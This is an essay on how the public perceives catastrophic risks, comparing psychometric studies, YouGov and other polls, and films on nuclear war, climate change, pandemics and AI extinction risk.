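### Does averaging make the map look too good?

In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), Sjöberg estimated that the psychometric paradigm explains only about 20 per cent of the variation in how risky people think hazards are. Supporters had reported 60 per cent or more, but they had averaged the ratings across people first.

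Averaging people's ratings can make the link between dread and risk look stronger than it is in the individual ratings, as an invented example shows. Suppose that three hazards have average dread ratings of 3, 5 and 7 on a ten-point scale, and that their average risk ratings are also 3, 5 and 7. Across these averages, dread explains all the variation in risk. Now suppose that each person's ratings are 2 points above or below the averages, and that people who rate a hazard above average for dread are no more likely than others to rate it above average for risk. Across the individual ratings, dread explains only 16 per cent of the variation in risk, because those ratings include the disagreements between people that averaging cancels out.

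Averaged data can reasonably be used to ask why Americans as a group rank nuclear power above bicycles, because the public's ranking of hazards is itself an average. They are little help in explaining why one person worries about AI and a neighbour doesn't.

Critics of the psychometric paradigm had often changed both the data and the question, comparing people where earlier researchers had compared hazards. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) used a survey in Santiago, Chile, to separate the effects of these two changes in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*. Each change reduced the paradigm's explanatory power by a similar amount.

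Sjöberg also doubts that dread makes people think a hazard is risky. They may instead dread it because they think it is dangerous, and a correlation between the two ratings can't show which came first. Sjöberg adds that the original nine qualities left out an important one, the sense that a technology tampers with nature.

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the order of the hazards had changed little in 35 years. Their participants' risk ranking correlated at 0.83 with the one from 1978, and two factors again accounted for most of the variation in the nine qualities. But they too averaged the ratings, so their results don't resolve Sjöberg's objection.

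Their participants also rated hazards that scored higher on dread as riskier on average, but rated those that scored higher on the unknown factor as less risky. This complicates the idea that people fear the unknown. Nuclear power was an extreme case on both factors in 1978. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth of the 30 hazards on the unknown factor, yet participants rated only handguns as riskier.

People also did not always want to reduce the risks they rated highest. In 1978, the riskier a hazard seemed, the safer people thought it should become, but this relationship had largely disappeared by 2013. On average, participants found the current risk from handguns roughly acceptable, while those who had rated the risks thought motor vehicles should be about eight times safer. A ranking by perceived risk can therefore differ substantially from a ranking by priority for action.

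The standard map makes the factors look more stable than they are. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), in the Journal of Risk Research, analysed Americans' ratings of covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Mass death, fatality and dread grouped together for all four, as did being unknown to the public and to scientists. But for two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor.

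Many warnings about AI concern loss of control. If control is a separate factor from dread, a person could agree that nobody will be able to control advanced AI and still not feel the dread that usually goes with a high rank. A single dread score that included control would not show this difference.

### Where AI falls

Researchers have begun to rate AI in this way, but mostly as an everyday technology. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology. They rated seven digital hazards, including malware, phishing and identity theft, on nine qualities much like those used in 1978. Only generative AI fell in the part of the map that is high on both dread and the unknown.

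The Italian workers' ratings are weak grounds for placing AI beside reactor accidents on Slovic's map, because the workers weren't thinking of a catastrophe. The questionnaire defined AI as software that produces text, images and video, and gave ChatGPT and DALL·E as examples. AI's position was also relative to the other hazards in the study, such as phishing, and dread was only moderate for all seven hazards. When the workers rated overall risk directly, they rated generative AI and internet browsing as the least risky. Perceived risk rose with dread for every hazard but had only a weak relationship with the unknown factor, so unfamiliarity seems to have done little to raise AI's ranking.

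A larger survey did include extinction. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them from Germany. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or become within ten years, including that it "destroys humanity". Each participant rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Participants weren't asked about dread, control or novelty, so the results can't place AI on the map, but they show how extinction compares with other fears about AI.

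The table gives average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100, so a likelihood of −20 is a rating a little below the midpoint, not a probability.

| Within ten years, AI | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Risk, public | Risk, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
| Can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| Decides who gets an important loan | 36 | 68 | 42 | 29 |
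| Determines warfare | 24 | 40 | 66 | 72 |
| Is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |

The public thought the destruction of humanity much more likely than the experts did, but gave it about the same risk rating as AI deciding who gets a loan, and rated 27 of the other statements as riskier. This is hard to reconcile with probability neglect, because if people had considered only how bad each outcome would be, they should have given extinction the highest risk rating. They may have rated it lower because they still thought it unlikely.

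The public may also have given these ratings little thought. Half the public participants finished the questionnaire, including about 75 ratings of AI statements, in under ten minutes. The public's answers also stayed closer to the middle of the scale than the experts' did. On average, the public rated the usefulness of AI destroying humanity at −29, on a scale that went down to −100. People who are unsure tend to choose answers near the middle, as Lichtenstein and colleagues' students did with causes of death, so the public's middling figure for the likelihood of extinction may reflect uncertainty more than belief.

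The experts gave lower risk ratings than the public on average across the 71 statements, but they rated warfare and criminal misuse as riskier. Brauner and colleagues recruited these experts, who specialized in AI rather than catastrophes, partly through their own professional networks.

People who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, as the affect heuristic predicts. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024) likewise found that people treat AI's social risk and its social value as opposites. The correlation doesn't prove that a general feeling produces both judgements, because a person might have judged the two separately and concluded that AI is dangerous and useless. But if people do rely on the heuristic, someone who finds a chatbot helpful may come to think an AI catastrophe is less likely without learning anything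 about catastrophes.

Familiarity may work similarly. In a Japanese study of public perceptions of AI risk, Tanibe (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in December 2024 about six possible consequences of AI's spread. The most common worry, shared by 66 per cent, was that AI would bring risks nobody had anticipated. Fewer people worried about unemployment, excessive trust in AI or damage to human dignity. Tanibe connects this result to the unknown factor in risk perception.

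People who felt that AI was a familiar part of life worried less about unanticipated risks. Those who knew more science worried more, so the worry wasn't just a product of ignorance. Tanibe suggests that this worry may fade as AI products spread. Dread may not fade with it, though, since Americans came to see nuclear power as much less unknown but still ranked it near the top for dread.

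## Have images and events pushed nuclear war and pandemics up the ranking?

Images may be one reason the dread of anything nuclear has lasted. In *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, the historian Spencer Weart (2012) argues that the images surrounding nuclear energy let fear crowd out facts. He calls them "one of the most powerful complexes of images ever created outside of religions" (quoted in a review by Gordin, 2012). If Weart is right, nuclear war may outrank other catastrophes partly because people have had so long to picture it.

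### The mushroom cloud and the smoke

The mushroom cloud took some time to become a symbol of doom. The first picture of an atomic explosion that Americans saw in print showed a fuzzy, dark cloud over a landscape they couldn't identify. According to *Seeing the Bomb, Imagining the Future*, a study of nuclear photography, the earliest pictures of atomic warfare were artistically modest and morally ambivalent. Within months of the war's end, the cartoonist Robert Osborn had drawn a smirking skull on the cloud. During the Cold War, the photograph of the cloud over Nagasaki, the Doomsday Clock and the "duck and cover" drills in schools came to symbolize an age of anxiety.

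A mushroom cloud shows a city being destroyed, but the main proposed route from nuclear war to human extinction is famine caused by smoke blocking the sun. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) traces how scientists arrived at this idea. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from cities, forests and oilfields burning after a nuclear war would cut the midday sunlight reaching the ground by at least half, and possibly by more than 99 per cent. Crops would fail, and many people who had survived the bombs would probably starve in the next few years.

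In 1983, a team that included the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that a 5,000-megaton nuclear war would reduce sunlight to a few per cent of normal and lower surface temperatures to −25°C. Sagan warned that people would not be able to escape by using a home shelter or flying to New Zealand.

This "nuclear winter" is much harder to picture than an explosion because it would unfold over months, and the deaths would come from hunger in places that no bomb had touched. Sagan's team seems to have recognised the difficulty, since it hired a public relations firm that recruited artists to paint the result. Yet Gordin's examples of what the word "nuclear" might bring to mind are mushroom clouds, fallout, radiation and cooling towers, not failed harvests.

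Ordinary people's descriptions of nuclear war are less vivid than Weart's argument might suggest. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly of Americans. When asked to describe a nuclear war, people typically gave about twice as much abstract as concrete content, and said more about ruined buildings than injured people. One person said, "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, spoke almost entirely about human suffering.

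People who expect everyone to be "blown up" are apparently imagining the destruction of one city repeated across the world. The RAND team thought that launching every warhead would most likely leave survivors, so these people may be ranking nuclear war high as a cause of extinction for a poor reason. Their ranking could still be right if smoke and famine would kill everyone who survived the blasts.

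Images didn't make people worry much either. In a Pittsburgh survey, people on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and most expected to die in it. But Fiske found that the typical American seldom thought about nuclear war.

### Ukraine and covid in the same survey

Nearly everyone has seen a picture of a mushroom cloud, so researchers can't measure the image's effect by comparing the public with a similar one that hasn't seen it. Sudden events allow a better test because they can serve as natural experiments, in which something outside researchers' control changes while much else stays the same.

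In January 2022, the polling company YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults to choose from a list up to three causes they thought most likely to bring about human extinction. It also asked whether the government should develop "realistic contingency plans" for each threat. YouGov had asked similar questions in 2016, and it repeated them soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and again in mid-2023. The table gives percentages. The 2016 figures for contingency plans are calculated from the increases YouGov reported.

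| | 2016 | January 2022 | After the invasion | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war a likely cause | 38 | 43 | 61 | 55 |
| Climate change a likely cause | 31 | 42 | 41 | 38 |
| Pandemic a likely cause | 27 | 30 | little changed | 29 |
| Wants plans for nuclear war | 76 | 79 | 87 | 88 |
| Wants plans for climate change | 75 | 81 | no similar rise | 82 |
| Wants plans for a pandemic | 73 | 84 | no similar rise | 87 |

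The share of the public choosing nuclear war rose by 18 percentage points in less than seven weeks, far more than chance differences between samples could explain. YouGov found the shares for every other cause effectively unchanged. Covid did not produce a similar rise for pandemics. After nearly two years of Covid, the share choosing a pandemic was only 3 percentage points higher than in 2016, which is within the margin of error.

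The question's format limits what the invasion figures can show. In January 2022 people chose about two causes each on average, so many of them could add nuclear war without dropping anything. They also picked the most likely causes of extinction without saying how likely extinction was. That month, 9 per cent thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, and YouGov (2023) found no increase the following year. The invasion seems to have changed which cause people chose much more than whether they expected extinction.

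### Availability, evidence or survival?

The availability heuristic can explain nuclear war's jump. Russia's invasion of Ukraine filled the news, and people could easily imagine it leading to a nuclear exchange. But the jump could also be a reasonable response to evidence, because a nuclear-armed country had started a major war in Europe. In March 2022, AP-NORC's *Concerns about nuclear weapons* (2022) reported that most Americans thought the invasion had made the use of nuclear weapons somewhere in the world more possible. That result doesn't show whether they reasoned their way to that view or held it because nuclear use was easy to imagine.

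Both explanations predict that nuclear war should rise while asteroids and volcanoes stay where they were. We can't tell which is right without knowing whether people raised their estimates by too much, and YouGov didn't ask for estimates. Someone whose estimate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 could tick the same new box as someone whose estimate rose from 1 per cent to 50 per cent.

Later surveys don't settle whether the jump came from new evidence of danger or from reminders in the news either. If it came from a burst of news, it should have faded as the news did. The figure slipped to 55 per cent in 2023. But Christine Shawcroft, in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, an article for the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, reports that two thirds of Britons chose nuclear war in YouGov's next survey. Field (2025), in *Likelihood of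 various human extinction events*, dates that survey to 20–21 January 2025, almost three years after the invasion. The war was still going on, so people still had both the evidence and the reminders.

Covid is harder to explain with the availability heuristic. By January 2022 almost anyone in Britain could think of examples of a pandemic's effects, but the share of people who chose a pandemic as a likely cause of human extinction had barely risen.

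The public's response to Covid makes more sense if people were learning from evidence. Covid showed that a new disease could spread around the world and do enormous damage, but it gave little reason to think that a disease could kill everyone. A reasonable person might therefore want much better preparation for pandemics without thinking extinction any more likely. The public's answers were consistent with this. Support for pandemic plans rose by 11 points, and in January 2022 pandemics ranked first for planning but still third as a cause of extinction.

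Another possibility is that covid both frightened and reassured people, and the two effects cancelled out. A pandemic would have become easier to imagine, but people had also watched humanity come through one. When YouGov asked people how the response of individuals and countries to covid had affected their confidence in humanity surviving an extinction threat, 19 per cent said their confidence had increased and 25 per cent said it had decreased.

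That suggests the pandemic hadn't reassured the public, although the question combined views of the virus with views of governments. Someone could have concluded that the virus was survivable and that governments were incompetent.

The age groups don't fit the reassurance explanation well. Among people aged 65 and over, 25 per cent had gained confidence and 16 per cent had lost it, but they were also the most likely to choose a pandemic, at 38 per cent. Among people aged 18 to 24, 14 per cent had gained confidence and 33 per cent had lost it, and only 18 per cent chose a pandemic. If reassurance were holding the pandemic figure down, the older group should have been less likely to choose a pandemic than the younger one. The gap between young and old predates covid, however, as YouGov found a similar one in 2016.

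The comparison between Ukraine and covid is also flawed because YouGov measured the effect of the invasion within about two weeks and the effect of covid after nearly two years. Its published comparisons skip from 2016 to January 2022, so they would miss a jump in the spring of 2020 that had faded by then. A survey taken during the first lockdown might have shown an effect much closer to that of the invasion.

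A more basic difficulty with using these figures to test availability is that the theory doesn't specify what people recall. Covid should have raised the figure if people recall pandemics in general, but it is a counterexample if they look for pandemics that ended humanity. The war in Ukraine included no nuclear explosion to recall, but people could imagine it leading to one, and on Tversky and Kahneman's account, people judge unprecedented events by such stories. With covid, they already knew an ending in which most people lived. The availability heuristic can be made to fit both results, but only by choosing which version of it to apply after seeing them.

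### What films changed

Films can help separate the effect of images from the effect of evidence. An invasion changes both what people can picture and how likely a nuclear war is, whereas a drama about nuclear war adds images but provides almost no evidence about its probability. Someone responding only to evidence would therefore have no reason to think war more likely after watching it.

In November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it, according to *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons had hoped the film would win the public over, while supporters of the arms build-up had feared it would cause hysteria. Psychologists had prepared surveys, and doctors had cleared their schedules to treat distraught viewers.

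The film made people think about nuclear war more and feel gloomier about what would follow one, including the food supply, medical care and their own chances of survival. Fiske's review found that the extra thinking faded after several weeks, while the emotional effects lasted at least a couple of weeks. But across more than a dozen studies, the film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought a nuclear war was or on what they wanted governments to do about it.

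Fiske found a similar pattern in an earlier study of a film about the actual bombings, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*. The film raised anxiety and made people less keen to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their views on policy. Showing real events therefore seems to have changed those views no more than showing fictional ones did.

The findings on likelihood are less consistent than the review implies. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed people before and after the film was broadcast and found that it substantially affected their estimates of the probability of nuclear war. Overpeck recounts that *Time* magazine reported a poll in which more people thought nuclear war unlikely after seeing the film than before.

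Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared in people who hadn't watched. These people had still been exposed to weeks of argument in the press, which may have affected them more than anything on the screen. That exposure also makes non-viewers a poor comparison group.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening ABC showed *The Day After*, both before and after the broadcast. Views of nuclear war and defence spending barely changed. Support for President Reagan rose, although many people had expected the film to damage the case for his policies. The film may not have caused this by itself, because ABC followed it immediately with an interview with Reagan's secretary of state, who told viewers that the United States had nuclear weapons only to make sure that nobody used them.

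*The Day After* may have come too late to change minds. Its audience had been seeing pictures of mushroom clouds for almost four decades, and one more set of pictures may make little difference to people who have seen so many. Powell also notes that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, the year before both the film and Sagan's campaign. The studies of the film therefore can't rule out that the earlier pictures, taken together, had already put nuclear war at the top of the ranking.

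Climate change is a useful comparison because people had seen far fewer films about it by 2004, when *The Day After Tomorrow* was released. In it, the collapse of an Atlantic current brings on a new ice age within days. In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) questioned 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, just before and after they watched the film.

Their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. That is about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers differ), which is usually considered a small effect. But they became slightly less inclined to think they would experience climate change in their lifetimes. That average fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale, an even smaller effect, but one that chance would rarely produce.

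So the film made people more worried about climate change but a little more doubtful that they would see it. Under the affect heuristic, feelings and judged risk should rise together. Viewers seem to have noticed that the film was exaggerating and doubted the danger itself as a result. One of the eleven people who came to discussion groups a month later asked, "How can you freeze the world in a day?" Another complained of not knowing where the truth ended and Hollywood began. Some said that their worry had soon given way to everyday life.

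Besides climate change, viewers also became more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of species, neither of which was the film's subject. A frightening film may put people in a mood that makes them more worried about similar hazards, which would raise concern about several at once and leave their ranking much the same.

*Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz's American study of the same film, found the opposite on likelihood. Americans who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than those who hadn't, and thought several of its effects more likely. The study's grant listing on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes three planned national surveys, before, during and after the film's run, to test whether it would change how likely and how severe people thought the effects of climate change would be.

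Lowe and colleagues followed the same people through one evening, so differences between people who like such films and people who don't can't explain their result. Leiserowitz compared people who had chosen to see the film with people who hadn't, and those who already took climate change seriously may have been keener to go. In Lowe's Norwich audience, though, only 5 per cent came because they were interested in climate or environmental films, while 74 per cent had liked the trailer. Neither study found an effect as large as the 18-point jump that followed the invasion of Ukraine.

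### Climate change without a mushroom cloud

In January 2022, climate change was only one point behind nuclear war in YouGov's survey, having gained 11 points since 2016. If striking images decided the ranking, the gap should have been much wider. The harm from climate change is slow and spread over the whole planet, and no single photograph sums it up. According to the publisher's summary of Weart's book, it has never aroused the same visceral dread as nuclear war.

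A theory of availability can cope with that high rank more easily than a theory of vividness can. People may think of climate change first simply because they hear about it so often. Constant discussion can make a danger easy to recall even if nobody has a clear picture of how it would end the human race. (Climate change isn't entirely without images, of course. The Norwich discussion groups mentioned melting ice caps, droughts and failing crops.)

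People's rankings also vary with their politics. In YouGov's January 2022 survey, 61 per cent of people who had voted Labour chose climate change as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 30 per cent of Conservative voters. For nuclear war the figures were 47 and 44 per cent. Labour and Conservative voters have presumably seen much the same floods and wildfires on television, so the images alone can't explain why Labour voters were twice as likely to choose climate change. The two groups may follow different news, trust different experts or adopt the views of politicians they support.

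People might also choose climate change because it is already happening. When asked what could cause extinction, they may instead answer the easier question of which danger is real and getting worse. That would explain how a slow hazard can rank so high, but covid was also real and under way in January 2022, and pandemics gained almost nothing. This may be because people expected covid to end and don't expect climate change to.

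## Where does the public rank AI, and why does the answer depend on the question?

In August 2025, 16 per cent of American citizens surveyed for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chose "robots / artificial intelligence" as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid all ranked higher. Ten weeks later, in a survey for Yahoo by YouGov (2025), 53 per cent of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity. The difference is probably due to the kinds of question asked, since opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in ten weeks.

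Other questions have produced even lower and even higher figures. In June 2026, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). That September, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of extinction risk from AI, asks people about extinction without mentioning AI and counts how many mention it.

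| Type of question | Poll | Who answered | What they had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | Existential Risk Observatory, August 2026 | 300 US adults | List three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years | 34% named it |
| Choice from a list | YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | Choose up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction" | 16% chose it |
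| One risk at a time | YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | Say how likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point | 53% said likely |
| One risk at a time | Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Say how concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% were concerned |
| Issue priority | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Give their two top issues | 6% included it |

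One person could consistently give both kinds of answer. Suppose a man who is struggling to pay his rent puts the chance of human extinction this century at 4 per cent from nuclear war, 3 per cent from climate change, 2 per cent from a pandemic and 1 per cent from AI. If a pollster asks him to name three causes of extinction, or to choose three from a list, he leaves AI out. If the pollster asks only about AI, he says he is somewhat concerned, because a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is a lot. If the pollster asks what will decide his vote, he says housing and prices. He therefore appears worried about AI in one survey and indifferent to it in the other three.

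### What people name without a list

Polls come closest to measuring availability when they ask an unprompted question, because people can only name what comes to mind. The Existential Risk Observatory recruits Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and asks them to list three events in order of probability. It counts "robots" or "computers" as AI, but not "technology".

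The share naming AI was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in August 2026. It rose fastest, by a little over one percentage point a month, in the few months after the release of ChatGPT and in the first eight months of 2026. AI had not caused a catastrophe for people to remember in either period.

Each survey had only 300 people, so chance could account for a good part of any one change. The rise from 24 to 34 per cent is compatible with a true increase of about 3 to 17 points, and even that range assumes Prolific's users are a random sample of Americans, which they aren't. The Observatory's report says that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34 per cent isn't very meaningful by itself. The series is better evidence that AI now comes to mind more often than of how many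 Americans think of it.

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, put a similar question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. They estimated that 58 per cent of the public would name climate change, 42 per cent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 per cent pandemics, 25 per cent asteroids or other cosmic events, and only 9 per cent AI. The neglect hypothesis predicts this order, with war and disease far ahead of AI, but people who had thought about AI and judged it less dangerous would have given the same answers.

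Comparing these answers with YouGov's British list from 2023 helps a little. Climate change did better unprompted than on the list, where 38 per cent chose it, and so did pandemics. That makes sense, because people nearly always filled all three spaces in Elsey and Moss's survey but chose only about two items from YouGov's list. On that basis AI should have fallen from 9 per cent to about 6 per cent on the list. Instead 17 per cent chose it. (Nuclear war also did better on the list, probably because many people who answered in their own words wrote simply "war".)

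Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible, or they may think of it but leave it out because they expect to look silly. Only the first is a failure of recall. If the second is right, some of the rise in the American series may have come from people who had been worried for years and were no longer embarrassed to say so.

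In the United States, though, only 16 per cent chose AI from YouGov's list in August 2025, while 24 per cent named it unprompted to the Observatory that December. The difference may come from who answered, since Prolific's users probably spend more time with computers than most people. The Observatory also asked only about the next 100 years, which gives people a reason to leave out asteroids and name AI instead. So a prompt doesn't always raise the figure, and two polls that differ in several ways can't show how much recall matters.

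### Competing for three places

In YouGov's August 2025 survey of Americans, 55 per cent chose nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change, 26 per cent a pandemic, 22 per cent an asteroid and 16 per cent AI. That put AI about level with volcanoes and tsunamis, at 15 per cent, and not far above a religious apocalypse, at 12 per cent. The margin of error was nearly 4 points, so the exact order in the middle of the list means little.

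When people can choose only three hazards from a list, the share choosing AI depends on what they think of the others. Eighteen per cent of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12 per cent of Democrats. That gap is small enough to be chance, but it may also reflect the two parties' views on climate change, which 56 per cent of Democrats chose and only 12 per cent of Republicans. Elsey and Moss suspected the same effect in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform were the most likely to mention AI and unusually unlikely to mention climate change.

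When pollsters ask about AI alone, American liberals worry more than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2026. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from 18–21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. Some of this difference reflects a real change since 2025, but a researcher who had only the list would have expected the wrong party to be more worried.

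### Rating AI by itself

In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Earlier questions in the survey had raised the idea of AI overtaking human intelligence and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people more worried. YouGov therefore asked another 1,000 people without those earlier questions, and with the option of saying that AI could not possibly end humanity, and 46 per cent were again concerned.

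The second survey also asked about eight other threats, one at a time. AI ranked fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 per cent each), a pandemic (53 per cent) and climate change (52 per cent). It ranked lower for likelihood, ahead of only a worldwide inability to have children and an alien invasion, with 44 per cent thinking AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. More people thought an act of God likely to do so (62 per cent) than were concerned about one (42 per cent), perhaps because some believers expect one without fearing it.

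Before any of these threats came up, only 43 per cent of the same people said they were concerned about human extinction from any cause, yet 66 per cent later said they were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed scenario more probable than a less detailed one that includes it. That uses the term loosely, since the answers were about concern, not probability. Still, naming a cause seems to have raised concern. The effect was small for AI, at 46 per cent, only 3 points above the general figure.

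The same thing may have happened in 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race and 41 per cent were concerned. Nuclear weapons are a technology, and two thirds of Americans had been worried three years earlier when asked about nuclear weapons alone.

The 53 per cent in the Yahoo survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents had to call each of five predictions about AI likely or unlikely, with no option to say they weren't sure, and each prediction had a majority calling it likely. Sixty-one per cent said AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, while 63 per cent said it would probably become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24 per cent must have given both answers.

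Just before this question, the survey asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative and, unlike here, let people say they weren't sure. Only 47 per cent answered "mostly negative". So at least a few people said AI was likely to destroy humanity but didn't expect its effect to be mostly negative. Many were probably agreeing with whatever the survey stated, or using "somewhat likely" to mean they didn't know.

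Quinnipiac's 73 per cent has a different weakness. Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and someone can sensibly be somewhat concerned about this while thinking it very unlikely. Many Americans do seem to think it very unlikely. In an earlier American survey that Elsey and Moss mention, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was around 15 per cent, but the most common answer was about 1 per cent.

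These people also differed in what they feared. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing it on their own. Someone in the first group who fears an AI-designed plague might choose "a pandemic" from YouGov's list.

### Alarm without priority

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought this but did not include AI in their top two issues, leaving about 2 per cent who thought it and did.

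Two in 27 is about 7 per cent, barely more than the 6 per cent of all voters who made AI a top issue. So voters who expected AI to end humanity were only slightly more likely than voters overall to put it first or second. Rounding makes the comparison rough, but only a large error could be hiding a strong relationship. The figures also mean that most voters who made AI a top issue didn't do so because they expected extinction. They may have been thinking of jobs or their children's schoolwork.

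The headline's "don't care" goes too far, because people can care a lot about something that ranks third. Lakshya Jain, who runs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. Some voters may instead have said "likely" without much conviction, as many people seem to have done in the Yahoo survey. Or they may believe that AI is dangerous but that no politician will do anything about it, and so see little point in voting on it.

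Fiske found a similar gap in the 1980s, when people gave nuclear war a substantial chance of happening but seldom thought about it, so the pattern isn't unique to AI.

People will also support policies on subjects they don't vote on. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that October wanted new regulations. Survey respondents can support a rule without giving up any other issue, but when they name their two top issues they have to leave out all the others.

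Chapman University's annual survey of American fears produces a different kind of ranking, based on how afraid people are of each item on a long list, from illness in the family to war. AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). Fear of AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh.

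Both of these fears are about damage to things people already worry about, rather than extinction, and people can picture them from the news, as a faked video of a candidate or a wave of redundancies. Marketplace's headline finding, that Americans fear AI more than climate change, holds for only some of the harms from AI. AI replacing people at work and damaging personal relationships both ranked just below climate change.

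How much people worry about a problem is different from its priority for action. David Brancaccio of Marketplace conflated the two when he suggested treating the survey as "a priority list" for anyone who wants to improve the world.

### Has concern risen?

Comparing polls that used different wording can produce a false trend. In October 2025, 53 per cent of Americans said extinction by AI was likely. In June 2026, 27 per cent of voters said so, and in September 2026 about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of it. Differences between the three pollsters' questions are a much more likely explanation for these figures than fear of AI halving by June and then more than doubling by September.

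In YouGov's repeated polling on AI ending humanity, concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov had already found an overall increase during 2025. How often people hear about AI may not fully explain these trends, because conservatives lived through the same three years of news without becoming more worried. They may have read different coverage or trusted different people to interpret it.

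Gallup (2026) has asked a broader question, whether AI does more harm than good. The share of Americans who thought so fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Their general view of AI had barely changed over the three years, although many more of the Observatory's participants now named it as a cause of extinction. A person can think that AI's good and bad effects balance out and still name it as a possible cause of extinction.

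The evidence on familiarity is just as mixed. In YouGov's April 2023 survey, 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. In Chapman's 2026 survey, people who used AI a lot worried about it less. The frequent users in 2023 were unusual in having taken up a new technology within months, and they may have read more about its dangers. The surveys also asked about different fears. Tanibe suggests that worry fades as AI becomes familiar, which could still be true of everyday harms but not of extinction.

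### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards an AI that could improve itself. The claim was narrower than some of the coverage implied. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but didn't call it fake.

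The post had more than 115 million views within a day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). By 10 September it had over 150 million. Coxon told Axios that he resigned two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

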